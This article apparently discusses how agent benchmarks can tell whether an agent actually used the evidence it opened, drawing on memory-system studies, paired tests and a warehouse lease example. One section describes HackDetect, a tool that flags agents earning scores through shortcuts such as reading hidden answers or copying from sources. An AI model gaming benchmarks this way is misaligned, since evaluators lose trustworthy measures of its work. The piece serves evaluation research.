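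Equal weighting makes the score sensitive to how a system packages its notes. One memory system's average share of relevant notes was 49.6% in one pass through the tasks and between 15.3% and 26.8% in the other three, partly because a note that the judge always considered relevant arrived with one other note in the higher-scoring pass and usually with three other notes in the lower-scoring ones. If each opened file were its own delivery, the score would be the share of opened files that the agent acted on. An agent that opened forty files and acted on two would score 0.05, even if it had good reason to check the rest.

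### What the method found

Xu and colleagues applied MemUse to 8,000 attempts by GPT-6 Luna at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three memory systems. MemGovern lets the agent search notes about past software bugs. Mem0 supplies facts from the agent's earlier conversations, and TencentDB adds general working principles and lists of available skills to every model call. The systems barely affected the share of tasks the agent solved, which was 72.7% to 73.4% with them and 73.0% without.

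| Memory system | Runs in which a relevant note reached the model | Relevant notes left unused | Runs in which a note helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemGovern | 27.3% | 51.3% | 4.0% |
| Mem0 (two configurations) | 12.0% to 12.4% | 77.1% to 79.7% | 3.7% to 4.5% |
| TencentDB | 99.8% | 75.1% | 7.1% |

If a score gave a point for exposure to relevant text, nearly every TencentDB run would have earned it, although the judge found a benefit in only 7.1% of them. Most of that exposure came from the working principles and other notes that recurred across many tasks. Excluding these notes, a relevant note reached the model in 14.3% of runs.

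An agent has little reason to act on a note that repeats what it already knows, but 48% to 90% of the unused relevant notes, depending on the system, contained something new. A note counts as unused if the judge found no sign of its use in the transcript, so the unused notes include any that influenced the agent without leaving a trace there.

Of the 714 notes that agents acted on, 421 helped, 16 did harm and 64 had no effect. The judge could not determine the effect of the other 213. Among runs in which a note helped and there was a completed test result, 23.2% still failed. A note about a different bug sent one agent to the wrong part of a program, but the agent recovered and solved the task. A benchmark that gave points for any use of a note would have rewarded the agent for following that one.

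### Two ways to draw the line

Judges can disagree about a run because their instructions define "use" differently. The difference matters most when an agent opens a file and then does nothing with it.

*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HackDetect, which looks for scores that agents earned through shortcuts, such as reading a hidden answer. It separately checks whether the benchmark left the shortcut accessible, how the agent engaged with it, and whether the affected work earned credit. If an agent reads a hidden file but nothing from the file influences its submission, HackDetect does not classify the score as misleading.

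Shao and colleagues tested HackDetect on a set of runs that included negative controls, in which an agent had read a held-out file without using it. HackDetect matched all 21 human labels. That is encouraging, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 13%, and only some of the runs were controls. On 53 other runs, HackDetect flagged 29 of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer. It flagged none of the other three, in which the agent had recalled the answer without using tools.

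Negative controls, such as runs where an agent opened the March letter and ignored it, would be just as useful for a benchmark that rewards reading. If a judge gives credit to these runs, it is measuring only whether the agent opened the file.

*Studying Without a Syllabus* (Samuel, Ursekar and colleagues, 2026) counts evidence as used at a much earlier point. In its experiments, one agent explores a collection of files or tools before anyone sets a task, and leaves notes for a second agent that will do the task. The judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, is told to count a note as used if the second agent opened it, even if the agent then visibly ignored it, but not if the agent saw only the file name.

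The table applies the three sets of rules to the warehouse folder, treating the final answer as the agent's action.

| What the agent does | Samuel and colleagues: used? | Shao and colleagues: affected the submission? | Xu and colleagues: influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the letter, never mentions it and answers 30 September | Yes | No | None |
| Opens the letter, mentions the six months and answers 30 September | Yes | No | Referenced |
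| Settles on 30 June from the calendar note, then opens the letter | Yes | No | None |
| Works out 30 June from the lease and the letter | Yes | Yes | Acted on |

Samuel and colleagues call their measure observed use and don't claim that it shows causal influence. The rule is a reasonable way to find out whether agents open the notes. But it is stricter for notes that the harness pastes into the prompt, which count only if the agent cites them or applies something distinctive from them. The researchers therefore warn against comparing rates of use between methods that deliver notes differently.

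Their results also show that this kind of use is a weak sign of the quality of the work. They compared runs of the same task with and without observed use, for 18 combinations of method and benchmark. Runs with observed use scored higher in eight combinations, lower in nine, and the same in one, with differences ranging from −0.054 to +0.112. These comparisons are observational, and an agent may have opened the notes because it was already struggling.

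### Withholding a fact

A judge can only infer what the agent would have done without the evidence. An experiment can test this by withholding or changing a fact and observing whether the output changes. Xu and colleagues mention several such methods for memory systems. One deletes a note and asks the question again, and another randomises which notes the agent sees.

In the tasks where agents had to write eight numbers into a program, Mohammadi and colleagues withheld some of the numbers, either by deleting the file that held the number or by replacing its contents with useless text of the same length. Each number had its own part of the program, with three Python files that depended on it and four tests. The researchers ran each condition six times.

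| Numbers withheld | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median tests passed, out of 32 | 32 | 24 | 16 | 8 | 0 |

The medians were the same for both kinds of removal, and each missing number caused exactly the four tests that depended on it to fail. In the runs with replaced contents, an agent could still open a file at the right path, so a point for opening it would have rewarded reading a file that no longer contained the fact.

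The result depends on careful controls. Mohammadi and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, because the tests contained the expected values. They made sure that no withheld number appeared elsewhere, and chose at random which parts to break. When they broke the first few parts instead, agents that worked in order met one failure after another and gave up, so the experiment measured the effect of giving up rather than the effect of missing information.

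When nothing was withheld, the typical run passed all 32 tests, so the agent must have used all eight numbers. This is much stronger evidence of use than a record of which files it opened. The score can show this because the researchers made each number necessary for the code and impossible to infer. In ordinary work, an agent can often infer a missing fact or find another way to do the task.

That difference helps explain why Xu and colleagues found so much less use. Their agent could solve 73.0% of its tasks without any notes, so ignoring a relevant note often had no consequences, whereas ignoring a withheld number in the other experiment always did.

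Mohammadi and colleagues repeated the experiment with Codex and four Claude models, withholding none, four or all eight of the numbers. Every agent completed all the work when no numbers were withheld, 50% to 53% when four were, and none when all eight were. Using more tokens recovered none of the lost work. With nothing withheld, Claude Haiku processed 5,730,807 input tokens to get the same perfect result that Claude Opus got with 459,122. The experiment shows that a large token count is no evidence that an agent obtained the facts it needed. It doesn't show that extra reading is useless when there is something to find, because the missing numbers were nowhere in the folder.

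### Changing a fact

Removing a fact can change an agent's behaviour as well as the information it has. When all eight numbers were missing, Opus reported in every run that it could not proceed, Haiku did so in one run of eight, and GPT-5 in Codex never did. Changing the fact instead keeps the file looking normal.

Mohammadi and colleagues did this with a written coding standard. The folder also contained working code that showed the better way to write some things. Agents wrote the better form in 100% of scored decisions when the standard matched the code, 33% when there was no standard, and 0% when the standard required the worse form. Each condition had ten runs, and together they produced 3,385 decisions. The agents clearly used the standard, but they followed bad advice as faithfully as good advice, so a score for use alone would have given full marks in both cases.

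Changing a fact can also show when an agent relies on what it learned in training rather than on what it reads. In another experiment, the researchers renamed parts of a software library that models already know. Agents used only the new name for 30% of the renamed parts when five names were changed, and for 18% when ten or nineteen were changed. For the rest, they reverted to the old name, mixed the two or invented a third. Recording only whether agents had seen the new names would have missed these errors.

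### A small paired test

A designer can run a similar test on the warehouse question with two copies of the folder. The copies differ only in the March letter, which sets a notice period of six months in one and five months in the other. The correct answers are 30 June and 31 July 2027, respectively. The designer removes the old calendar note, which would give away the first answer, and runs the agent ten times on each copy.

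The test measures how much more often the agent answers 31 July when the letter supports that date:

$$F = P(\text{31 July} \mid \text{five months}) - P(\text{31 July} \mid \text{six months}).$$

Subtracting the second term corrects for any tendency to give that answer regardless of the letter. Suppose the agent answers 31 July in eight of the ten runs with the five-month letter and in none of the others. Then $F$ is 0.8. Ten runs are enough to distinguish this agent from one that ignores the letter, but not to rank two similar agents, because the 95% interval for eight successes in ten runs is about 0.49 to 0.94.

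| Usual answer with six months | Usual answer with five months | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June | 31 July | The agent used the letter |
| 30 September | 30 September | The agent relied on the lease alone |
| 30 June | 30 June | The agent had another source for the date |

The designer should also check whether the clause reached the model, to distinguish an agent that ignored the clause from one that never found it. The copies look the same to the agent until it sees the clause, so it should be equally likely to find the clause in either copy, unless it searches for the words "six months". The designer can then compare only the runs in which the agent saw the clause. For a more precise comparison, the designer could save one run just before the agent opens the letter and continue it several times with each version of the letter.

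Everything except the notice period has to stay the same, including how the harness presents the file. Behnam and colleagues gave models the same ten messages under two headings, "retrieved memories" and "earlier turns from this chat". The first heading raised the models' use of the messages by 10 to 14 percentage points, even in replies that didn't need them.

The questions also need to depend on the evidence. When Behnam and colleagues replaced the three most recent messages with the ones their records marked as necessary, reply quality rose by an average of 0.140 on a scale from 0 to 2, but by 0.455 on items whose reference reply depended on the recorded messages. An average over questions that mostly don't depend on the evidence can therefore hide a large effect on those that do.

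### What the paired test misses

An agent can notice something that doesn't affect its answer. For example, it may notice the mention of a leaking roof in the March letter and rightly leave it out of an answer about the notice period. Changing the sentence about the roof wouldn't change the answer, so the test would not detect any use of that sentence.

Checking whether the answer changes when a file is edited also gives no credit for evidence that an agent correctly dismisses. Suppose the folder contains an unsigned draft from May that proposes a four-month notice period. A careful agent reads the draft, notices that it is unsigned and keeps its answer of 30 June. If the designer changes four months to two, the answer stays the same, as it would if the agent had never opened the draft. The designer can test whether the agent read the draft by changing the reason for dismissing it. If both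 parties have signed the draft in the second copy of the folder, the answer should change to 31 August.

The agent may also already know the fact being tested. If the owner's prompt mentions the six-month period, an agent may answer 30 June for both copies. In the copy with the five-month letter, the prompt contradicts the file, and it isn't obvious that the agent should trust the file. Inventing the facts makes it less likely that the agent knows them from training, but the designer still has to check that the prompt doesn't give them away. Similarly, if two files state the notice period, changing only one may leave the answer unchanged even though the agent read and compared both.

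A benchmark built only from pairs where the answer should change would encourage agents to use everything they see. Behnam and colleagues found that models already tend to do this. When a message needed nothing from the past, models without any context never drew on the past, but models given ten earlier messages chosen without regard to relevance did so 60.8% of the time. The designer should therefore also include pairs in which the changed text is irrelevant and the answer should stay the same.

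Even a well-designed paired test measures how an agent tends to behave, not what it did in a single run, so it is better suited to checking a judge than to awarding points. If the judge reports that agents used the letter in most runs but $F$ is close to zero, the judge is probably giving credit for exposure to the letter alone.

### Reading credit only for used files

In the worked example with 100 files, the broad reader beat the selective reader 0.60 to 0.56, although it used fewer facts. Suppose the designer gives reading credit for a required file only if the agent used the fact in it.

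| | Broad reader | Selective reader |
|---|---|---|
| Points for use | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 |
| Required files opened and used | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Points for reading | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 |
| Score | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The selective reader now scores higher because the broad reader no longer gets credit for five files whose facts it didn't use. Opening another file now raises an agent's score only if the agent uses what it finds there.

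The selective reader still loses 0.04 because two of its facts came from the prompt. Let $u$ be the share of required facts an agent used, and $p$ the share it used without opening their files. With weight $w$ on reading, the score is

$$(1-w)u + w(u-p) = u - wp.$$

If an agent gets every fact from the files, $p$ is zero and its score is $u$, so the reading term adds nothing. In other cases, the term only penalises agents for already knowing facts. Without it, the broad reader would score 0.50 and the selective reader 0.60.

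If the designer keeps the reading term, the result depends on how the judge treats files that an agent read but ignored. The broad reader has five such files, and it ties if the judge wrongly credits three of them. HackDetect's error rate on runs without copying was much lower than three in five, at 2 in 12, though on a different task. Samuel and colleagues' rule for opened files would count all five as used, and the broad reader would again win, by 0.60 to 0.56.
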